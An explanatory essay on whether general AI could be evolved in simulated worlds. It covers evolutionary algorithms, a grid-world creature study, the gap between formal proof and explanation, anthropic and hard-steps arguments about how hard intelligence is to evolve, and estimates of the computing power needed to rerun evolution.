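# Evolving general AI in simulated worlds, and what is lost in proof and explanation

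## What it means to evolve an AI in a simulated world

Artificial evolution produces computer programs without anyone writing them by hand. A computer holds a population of candidate programs, copies some of them with small random changes, discards others, and repeats this over many generations. Computer scientists call this an evolutionary algorithm. Most people who use one want something modest, such as a controller that keeps a robot upright.

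A more ambitious use is to run evolution in a simulated world, with its own space, resources and rules, until general AI appears. General AI matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The precedent for this approach is life on Earth, where evolution eventually produced the human brain without a designer.

### Where the idea comes from

Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write by hand a program able to pass for a person in conversation. As a quicker method, he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Nobody would get the child right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, the alterations to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would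 be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages" and because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness need not wait for a random mutation to fix it.

In the 1970s the American computer scientist John Holland turned the analogy into a working technique, the genetic algorithm. From the same decade onward, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolution's success on Earth was a reason to expect machine intelligence. The field of artificial life took shape in the late 1980s, and its researchers built worlds such as Tierra and Avida, in which programs compete to copy themselves. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) described a world of creatures with evolving brains, built partly to search for a path to artificial intelligence. *AI-GAs* (Clune,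 2019) called for algorithms that generate general AI with as little human design as possible.

The leading AI systems of 2026 come from gradient training rather than evolution in a simulated world. Gradient training uses calculus to adjust a program in ways that reduce a specified measure of error.

### One creature, step by step

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the evolutionary loop simple enough to follow from start to finish. Their world is a grid, and one of their maps is a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other.

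The creature inherits a genome of 22,465 numbers. These are the weights of a neural network, a layered arithmetic formula that turns input numbers into output numbers. Each weight sets how strongly one quantity in the formula affects another. At every time step the simulator gives the network the creature's age, health and supplies, the resources in its grid cell, and a compass reading. The network returns a probability for each of eight actions: rest, turn one way or the other, step forward, eat one of three resources, or reproduce. The simulator picks one at random according to those probabilities and carries it out. The network has no memory, so the same inputs always give the same probabilities.

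Each action costs a little energy and water. If either runs out, the creature's health drops fast, and at zero it dies and its supplies fall to the ground where it stood. Old age kills it eventually in any case. But if it has eaten enough biomass (the material that every body requires) and the simulator draws "reproduce", a child appears in the cell behind it. The child receives some of the parent's supplies and a copy of the parent's weights, with a small random amount added to each:

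w(child) = w(parent) + ε

Here ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03. A creature's weights are set at birth and stay fixed throughout its life.

That is the entire mechanism, and the program never measures how well a creature is doing. A child whose random changes make it slightly more likely to eat when food is present tends to live longer and leave more children, which inherit the change. In one run on the beach map, creatures that wandered ashore at first died there and left their biomass behind, so food piled up on land while it ran short in the sea. At around 150,000 steps, some creatures began walking inland to eat and then back to the sea to drink, a behavior nobody had specified.

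Other worlds use more elaborate genomes. In PolyWorld, as Yaeger describes, the genes set a creature's size, strength and maximum speed, how many neurons it has and how densely they connect, rather than storing the weights directly. Each creature inherits genes from two parents, and its connections keep changing during its life.

### How much the designer directs

Designers usually steer evolution with a fitness function, a score they write to decide which candidates get copied. For the beach creature, the score might be the biomass eaten in a thousand steps, with the top tenth of the population reproducing. Evolution then selects for what the score measures, which does not always lead to what the designer wanted. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studies this problem with a robot in a maze. If robots are scored by how close they end up to the exit, evolution can settle on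 ones that drive into a dead end beside it, because the true route starts by leading away from the exit. The paper calls such a score deceptive and notes that good scores are hardest to write for ambitious goals.

Undirected evolution drops the score. Creatures multiply only by surviving and reproducing in their world, as on the beach.

Between these lies novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced. It keeps a score, but the score rewards being different rather than being good. The algorithm summarises what a candidate did as a point x in a space of behaviours and computes the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier novelties:

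ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ

Candidates with a high ρ get to reproduce. A two-legged robot earns credit for falling over in a new way, and once evolution has used up the ways of falling, the next new behaviour is to stay upright for a while. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, this search needed significantly fewer trials to find a robot that reached the exit than a search that rewarded closeness to it. The designer still has to decide which differences between behaviours count when defining the function dist, and Lehman and Stanley say that this measure must suit the domain.

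Real systems do not always fit these distinctions. PolyWorld may use an improvised fitness function that rewards eating, mating, living a full lifespan and moving, but only until its population can sustain itself. Some of Yaeger's populations sustained themselves without it from the start, while others depended on it throughout.

Genesis, a platform built to run without a fitness function, is a harder case. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) argues that a survival constraint is a different kind of thing from a score. Genesis rejects any offspring that needs more than a set amount of resources to run, and does not reward the rest for using less. That distinction seems right as far as it goes, but Sharma (2026) also reports in *Genesis* that the platform picks survivors by comparing them on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction,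 which are criteria somebody chose. A regulator adjusts the severity of the constraints to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable, and an archive reintroduces old genomes when novelty runs low. Without either one, over 90 per cent of runs failed, against 42 per cent with both. Calling Genesis "fitness-free" is fair in that it has no score, but generous given its chosen criteria and these controls.

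How much the experimenter directs evolution may also affect what kind of brain results. Yaeger (2009), in *How Evolution Guides Complexity*, found that the complexity of creatures' neural activity correlated with how well adapted their behaviour was, but only when natural selection had produced the complexity. The correlation disappeared when he generated the complexity at random or used a genetic algorithm to optimise for it.

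### What the designer chooses anyway

Even on the beach, where selection really is undirected, people chose nearly everything else: the terrain, the resources, the available actions and what each one uses up, the sensors, the size of the network and the amount of mutation. Bejjani and colleagues varied many of these, and the outcomes changed a great deal.

On a beach of 256 by 256 cells, populations with a compass learned the trip inland in 15 of 16 runs, while those without one never learned it and died out. Mutation size also had to fall within a range. At a tenth of the usual size, creatures did not adapt and the population went extinct, and it also went extinct at ten times the usual size. The usual size depended partly on hardware, because the team stored weights as low-precision numbers to fit more creatures into memory and found that they then needed larger mutations. In separate runs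 where creatures could attack each other, halving the damage of an attack made fighting less worthwhile, and attacks became much rarer even though the team had set no goal of peacefulness.

"Undirected" therefore describes only how agents are selected. A designer who sets no goal can still strongly influence the result, even by accident, by choosing which behaviours help agents survive and reproduce. Nobody has a theory of how rich a world must be to produce a given level of intelligence. Aaron Walsman, who led the beach study, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that he does not know whether something like a virtual octopus would need a vast world or only a small, well-designed one. He also said that the work is not meant to produce a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term.

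### Hand design and gradient training

A programmer could write the beach creature's behavior directly, as a rule that when its water is low, it faces the sea and walks until wet. They would write every part of that program for a purpose. Turing wrote that the goal in such work is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, and that even then it is hard to achieve. Clune uses "manual AI approach" more broadly, to mean inventing the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then fitting them together. In his view, most machine learning research takes this approach, because people still design the components even when a computer finds the weights. He doubts that combining dozens or hundreds of these components will be easy.

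Gradient training also begins with random weights, but it changes them differently. The designer supplies a loss function, which Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, define as the error between the network's prediction and the true value. Calculus then shows, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and the training program moves each weight a small step the other way:

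w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

L is the error and η is the step size. To train the beach creature this way, someone would have to supply the right action for many sensor readings. The alternative is reinforcement learning, where the designer awards points (for eating, say) and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total of future points, with later points counting for less.

A network trained this way resembles an evolved one in that nobody intends any particular weight. But each adjustment in training is based on a stated quantity, L, so part of the explanation for a weight's value is that moving it there was expected to reduce L. A weight in the beach creature has that value only because the creature's ancestors carried roughly the same one and lived long enough to reproduce.

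Gradient training also gets far more information from each trial than evolution does. One step gives a separate correction for each of 22,465 weights, whereas a creature's whole life gives only a count of its children. Turing described a similar limit on teaching by reward and punishment alone, where the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

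Defining the error a network is trained to reduce leaves much of its behaviour unspecified. The network can score very well on its training examples and still do something unwelcome on a new input. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, but able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Clune likewise thinks an algorithm for generating AI would probably produce a complex machine whose workings nobody understands.

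### Proof and explanation

Such a machine can lack a proof, an explanation, or both. A proof here is a mathematical demonstration that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers, not only for those somebody tested. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers call producing such a proof formal verification. An explanation is an account of why the system behaves as it does that lets a person predict its behavior in new cases.

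Either can exist without the other, and a beach creature is enough to show it. Imagine a simplified one with ten on/off sensors and a compass that has four settings. It can receive only 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 different readings. Let the specification be that when water is low, the probability of reproducing stays below one per cent. A computer can run the network on every one of the 4,096 readings and check. If all of them pass, that is a proof, and a complete one, since a network without memory can do nothing on a given reading that the check has not already covered. Yet the person holding the result has no idea why the network holds back, and could not say what would happen if someone added an eleventh sensor. (The method does not stretch far. Some of the real creatures can see, and their vision supplies 196 numbers at a time. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be about 10⁵⁹ combinations.)

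The real compass creatures are the opposite case, with an explanation but no proof. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the creatures get home by a simple rule. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads to water, but no rule that simple works around a lake or a channel. This explanation predicts that creatures without a compass should do worse everywhere, and that creatures with one should struggle more around lakes and channels. The results fit these predictions. With a compass, populations learned to forage inland in all eight runs on the island and the isthmus, but in only five of eight on the lake and channel maps. The explanation deserves moderate confidence, because it was proposed after the results were known and eight runs is not many. Nobody has shown that any particular creature will reach water from every cell on the map. The team also cannot replay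 a run to check what happened, because tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor make a second run with the same starting conditions unfold differently.

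## What natural evolution shows about feasibility

The creatures on the beach learned to find food and water, which is far short of general AI. The main reason to think simulated evolution could go much further is that natural evolution already has, by producing people.

Moravec made this case in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought intelligent animals show the same about intelligent machines. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes his conclusion that these animals should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". It also quotes a later version by the philosopher David Chalmers, whose premises are that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution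 can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Few people would dispute Chalmers's claim about what evolution did. The argument's success depends almost entirely on the step from evolution to engineers, and that step leaves the engineers' method open. Moravec himself used evolution as a guide to which abilities to build first, which doesn't require evolving anything. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he observed that almost all the natural systems with the abilities AI researchers want are large animals that move around, and he argued from this that roving robots were the direct path to human-level machines.

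### Two arguments with a shared beginning

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people tend to run together. Both start from the same premises:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If that is so, then getting to human intelligence is "non-hard" for an evolutionary process.

"Non-hard" means roughly that a planet with life on it can expect to get there without extraordinary luck.

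The next steps in the *argument from problem difficulty* are that if the task is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, and that engineers will probably finish such a task before too long. In the slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman describes evolution as setting an upper bound on difficulty. Evolution makes random changes to what already exists, while people have theory and foresight, and civilisation has managed several things that are hard for evolution, such as fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But people also have less time and fewer resources than evolution had, and the advantage of foresight may vary from problem to problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that the optimism about engineers has to be based on something other than evolution. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"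 by Hans Moravec* raised this kind of doubt in 1976, finding no guarantee that the ideas AI researchers then had would be enough for human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power of the day.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* replaces the claims about engineers with a claim about computers. According to this argument, computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much selection as led to human intelligence in nature, and running evolutionary algorithms on them will then produce comparable results, including systems with human-level intelligence.

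Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms bears on evolving general AI in a simulated world. The conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty would still be true if engineers reached general AI by gradient training and every simulated world failed to produce it. Evolving general AI needs less cleverness but far more computation, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that even a century of steady hardware improvement would supply enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution.

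Both arguments fail if premise 2 is false, but this is a bigger problem for the evolutionary route. If Earth was the only success among a vast number of planets with life, an engineer with a good theory might still find a shortcut. Someone relying on selection alone might have to simulate a vast number of worlds to get one success, which would increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude.

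### What our own existence can show

Evolution's success on one planet is problematic as support for premise 2, and Shulman and Bostrom use two possibilities to explain why. In the first, *Non-hard Intelligence*, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, small improvements lead up to human level, and most planets with life produce a species like ours. In the second, *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such a species.

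In both cases, scientists who looked into their own past would find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the planets where evolution failed have no observers. Humans may owe their existence to a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets and a long run of improbable mutations. But as *Observer selection effects* points out, every intelligent species would have such coincidences in its past.

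Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it in other animals is evidence that it is not so hard. Intelligence can't be tested this way, because any planet with people on it has intelligence, however hard it is to evolve.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how much one's own existence should count as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce two leading, conflicting answers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

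Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves as part of. Here, that group is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 10 people in 1,000 are after tails. If you see that your room is one of the first ten, that result is a hundred times more likely after heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

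Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. A hundred times as many people are created if the coin lands tails, so before you see the room number you should think tails a hundred times more likely than heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, and the two effects cancel.

| Assumptions | Probability of heads before seeing the number | Probability of heads after seeing it |
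|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling only | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Sampling and Self-Indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

In the case of evolution, planets take the place of rooms. Under Self-Sampling alone, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, whether success is common or rare. So long as the universe is big enough for evolution to succeed somewhere, the observation "evolution produced us" is certain under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, so it doesn't change their probabilities. Someone who began undecided between the two should stay undecided until other evidence comes in.

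Self-Indication strongly favors the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve. If most planets with life produce observers like us, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers as there would be under Hard Intelligence, and the odds shift by that factor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, even someone whose other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

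However, Self-Indication seems to favour moderate difficulty over the easiest evolution imaginable, with intelligence typically taking billions of years but arriving fairly reliably. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would appear so late and see no one else.

This would be a quick way to establish premise 2, but I would not put much weight on it because it answers a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Self-Indication also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain that we live in one, which many people find hard to accept. Supporters of Self-Indication can accept that and consider the evolutionary argument nearly won, but everyone else needs evidence from the history of life.

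### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under Self-Sampling, each case of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently arrive at the same ability, is still evidence that the ability is not wildly improbable. The selection effect covers only what intelligent observers needed in their own ancestry, so it doesn't guarantee that they will find other clever species around them.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, and Shulman and Bostrom list memory, visual communication and tool use among their abilities. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Hoffmann quotes, calls cephalopods "an independent experiment in the evolution of large brains and complex behavior". The human line split from that of crows about 300 million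 years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test by recognising their own reflections.

These cases are evidence against any theory that complex learning, memory or tool use could evolve from a worm's nervous system only by extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence might be hard in other ways.

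One gap is that all these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor. Such nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so under Self-Sampling their origin could have been arbitrarily improbable. Some obscure feature of the ancestral worm may also have made large brains possible. Eyes offer a parallel. They evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Their repeated evolution therefore doesn't show that eyes are easy to evolve without that inheritance.

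Animal intelligence also doesn't show that evolution can easily reach human level. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution cannot extend that far, much as a chess program can beat people at chess without being a step towards anything else. No second species has reached human level, which suggests the step is hard, but this evidence is weaker because people have taken over the niche for tool-users and caused mass extinctions. If the first such species usually prevents another from evolving, most civilisations will find no other species at their level, even where intelligence evolves easily.

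Shulman's slides leave three interpretations open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, there may be a hard step between clever animals and people, or the ancestral brain may have been a lucky design that extended well.

### How many hard steps

The timing of evolution on Earth provides separate evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter began this line of argument in 1983, when he compared how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth with how long Earth can support life. The two periods are of the same order, although biology and the Sun's lifetime seem unrelated. Carter reasoned that the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence could be almost anything. If it were far shorter than the habitable period, people should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it is probably far longer, and that Earth was lucky to produce intelligence in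 the time available.

Carter attributed the luck to a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls an essential step hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, illustrates the idea with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but the example counts only successful attempts. In those attempts, the easy locks open quickly, while the three hard ones take about equally long, because each had to open within the hour. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

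The mathematics is short. If each of *n* hard steps has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete, the chance of finishing all of them within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the planets that finish within the habitable period *t*ₕ, the share that had finished by time *t* is therefore:

(*t* / *t*ₕ)ⁿ

On current estimates, Earth has about a billion habitable years left, so people arrived about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of the planets that completed them all in time would have done so this early, as Hanson calculated. With a hundred, the share would be about two in ten billion. Arriving this early is therefore strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps.

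The dates of the steps in Earth's history are no evidence about how hard each step was. The difficulty of the individual steps drops out of the formula, so an extremely hard step looks the same as a moderately hard one, as with the million-year lock and the ten-hour lock. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's dates and would be enough to defeat premise 2.

The model also predicts that hard steps will be far apart in time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. That is encouraging for engineers who think the difficult part of intelligence evolved recently, though a single hard step may be enough to stop them. A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, describes how such a step might escape notice. A crude mental module could do a job passably for a long time until a much better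 one appeared by luck and replaced it, while ordinary selection shaped the rest of the brain before and after.

Shulman and Bostrom describe another case that we could not detect from the dates of evolutionary events. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that does not extend to human-level intelligence. The animals that have them might then occupy every niche a better design would need. Human-level intelligence would be rare, but the few planets that began with the right design would still have a normal evolutionary timetable.

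### Oxygen and the 2025 reassessment

Carter ruled out the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he could think of no reason why it would then have arrived so late. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it arrived late because people could not have breathed the air for most of Earth's history. Permanent human settlement needs more than half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals also could not evolve until oxygen rose, though they needed less of it. On this view, each step towards intelligence may have been likely once conditions allowed it.

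Supporters of hard steps point to innovations that seem to have happened only once, such as oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the complex cell. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and shut out later attempts, or other lineages may have succeeded and died out without trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as unique. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody today could tell that this had happened twice.

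Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They concede that the five steps researchers most often propose are spaced fairly evenly, as his model predicts. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but adds the slow changes in the planet to it. In the original version, the last of *n* steps falls on average at *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, so an arrival four-fifths of the way through suggests four hard steps. Watson inserts periods totalling Δ during which the next step cannot happen, while oxygen builds up, for example. The average time of the last step becomes:

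(*n* *t*ₕ + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to between two and three steps, including the emergence of people. Telescopes may eventually help decide the matter. Planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be very rare if Watson is right, but common among Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right.

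Much of this dispute concerns photosynthesis and complex cells, which the designer of a simulated world does not have to evolve. The step from clever animals to people matters more for AI, and oxygen explains less of its timing. The air had contained enough oxygen for some 400 million years before people appeared, and Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any point in the last 500 million. He therefore counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues doubt that it was a distinct step. They cite comparative research that found precursors of every higher human cognitive ability in other animals, and they suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives. Biologists cannot yet say who is right because they have only one surviving lineage to study.

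### How far the argument reaches

Natural evolution shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, and that variation and selection can produce it without a designer. Observation selection effects don't weaken this conclusion, because one success is enough to prove that something is possible.

In assessing how hard intelligence is to evolve, Shulman and Bostrom find that Self-Sampling gives "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support" for premise 2. Clever animals evolved in separate lineages, which makes it less likely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to a crow's brain. The timing of evolution is also evidence against a long series of hard steps. But Carter's reasoning suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. Shulman's slides add that none of this evidence is overwhelming, so people who start with different opinions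 can still reasonably disagree.

The evolutionary record is most encouraging for someone building a simulated world from the point when neurons already exist. Bejjani and colleagues also started at that point, by giving every creature a neural network at birth. But if early nervous systems evolved into human brains because of a lucky feature of how they worked, artificial networks might lack that feature, and the record of life on Earth would be a poor guide to what selection could produce from them.

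## The computing power needed to repeat evolution

Even if artificial networks can do what early nervous systems did, selection takes computing power. The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes that computers will soon supply enough of it, and several researchers have tried to estimate how much is needed. They count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The totals are so large and uncertain that researchers mostly compare them by orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. The main estimates treat Earth as a typical case, so if Earth was lucky, the computing power needed is higher.

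### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first exclude most of life from their estimate. Computers run on electricity, so there is no need to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy, although much of past natural selection may have acted on them. If the key ideas for AI lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, there were also far fewer relevant trials. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar simple cells are alive today, compared with about 10¹⁹ insects.

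Testing the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computing power. To test a brain, a simulator plausibly has to let it develop, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals. They give every insect the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That comes to 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiply by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

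The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on the level of detail. Shulman and Bostrom then imagine squeezing a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, so the computer has to work a billion times faster than nature:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × cost per neuron × 10⁹

| Neuron model | Cost per neuron (FLOP/s) | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
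| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small and should be about 10³⁴. A low end of 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with about one operation every thousand seconds, and every model they list needs more than that.

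The correction strengthens their case for pessimism about hardware. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were improving by a factor of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply the K computer's speed by about 10¹⁵, to 10³¹ FLOP/s, which just about reaches the printed low end. Reaching the corrected low end would take another twenty years.

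These figures are speeds, whereas most other estimates are totals. Multiplying each speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the totals in the last column. A computer that took ten years could be ten times slower, but it would do the same amount of arithmetic.

### Counting worms

The best-known total comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when people could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The largest of her six biological comparisons, which she called anchors, is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

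Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the animals themselves she uses nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive at any time. She takes 10²¹ as the typical population and assumes that each worm's nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per second for each of its roughly 7,500 synapses. Together the worms do 10²⁵ FLOP/s:

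10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Seven billion people would add about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at her estimate for the human brain, but there were no people for most of this period.

Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, because 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each also come to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Almost all of the remaining difference comes from how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Nobody knows how much detail is needed for biological brains, and published estimates for the human brain alone run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. There is some reason to favour low estimates for an artificial world, since its creatures do not need biological neurons. A network the size of the beach creature's can learn to travel inland for food, and it needs roughly 45,000 operations per time step, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight.

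Cotra treats 10⁴¹ FLOP as a conservative upper anchor. She sees about a 90 per cent chance that this amount or less would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, but only a 10 per cent chance that the evolution anchor is the right one. One reason is that engineers seem to be more efficient than evolution. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP, less than a second's worth of computation by our ancestors. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

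Cotra's 90 per cent estimate covers any training method that researchers could devise within a few years, given that much computing power, not just simulated evolution. Someone could agree with it and still doubt that a simulated world would produce general AI with the same computing power. Cotra also says that she spent less time on this anchor than on the others and that more research could easily improve the inputs.

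### Paying for the world as well as the brains

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world that the animals live in. Their neurons need something to respond to. Similarly, a computer that trains a Go program has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. Sempere did not know how rich the simulated world must be, so he gave two very different examples. The video game Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere might overwhelm today's supercomputers.

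*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates the total computation for such examples. Over a billion years, the hardware that runs Minecraft would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a supercomputer used for atmospheric simulation would add about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP. But one copy of Minecraft simulates a world for only a few players, and this world would have to serve 10²¹ worms, each of which has to touch, taste and push something. The computing power needed depends on how many creatures share the world and how much of it each one can notice.

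A commenter in the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* calculated how much computing power could be given to the simulated world. If simulating the brains takes 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, a designer could use another 4 × 10²⁴ on the world without changing the total much. Earth's surface is 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A plot of ten metres by ten would get about as much as a high-end graphics card provides, which could support very detailed physics. Divided among the worms, the same budget would give each only about 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm a modest graphics card of 10¹¹ FLOP/s would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms matter that much and preferred to give a card to each of ten billion human-sized creatures, which would fit easily within the original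 budget.

Sempere replied that dividing the planet into plots is harder than it sounds, because things move across the boundaries and the world has to stay consistent. He also thought that a world of many interacting agents would be harder to split between processors. This is a serious difficulty for selection without a score, because other creatures are much of what a creature has to cope with.

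Cotra expects simulating the world to take much less computation than running the brains. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion, she points out that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she sees no reason why the computation needed for worlds should grow faster than that needed for the agents in them. This argument is reasonable for training a large model on a game, but weaker for an evolutionary run in which a typical brain needs only 10⁴ FLOP/s, because a game that uses as much computation as a modern AI player would use vastly more than a worm's brain.

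Jennifer Lin, whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, says that besides an environment, a designer would need simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world, and a space of possible brain designs at least as rich as the one evolution searched. Brains have complex feedback connections and can rewire themselves during life, and nobody knows how to specify a comparable space for a computer. In *A review of the bio anchors report*, Lin says this could undermine the use of the evolution anchor as a bound. If the simulated genomes cannot describe a suitable brain, selecting among them for longer will not produce one.

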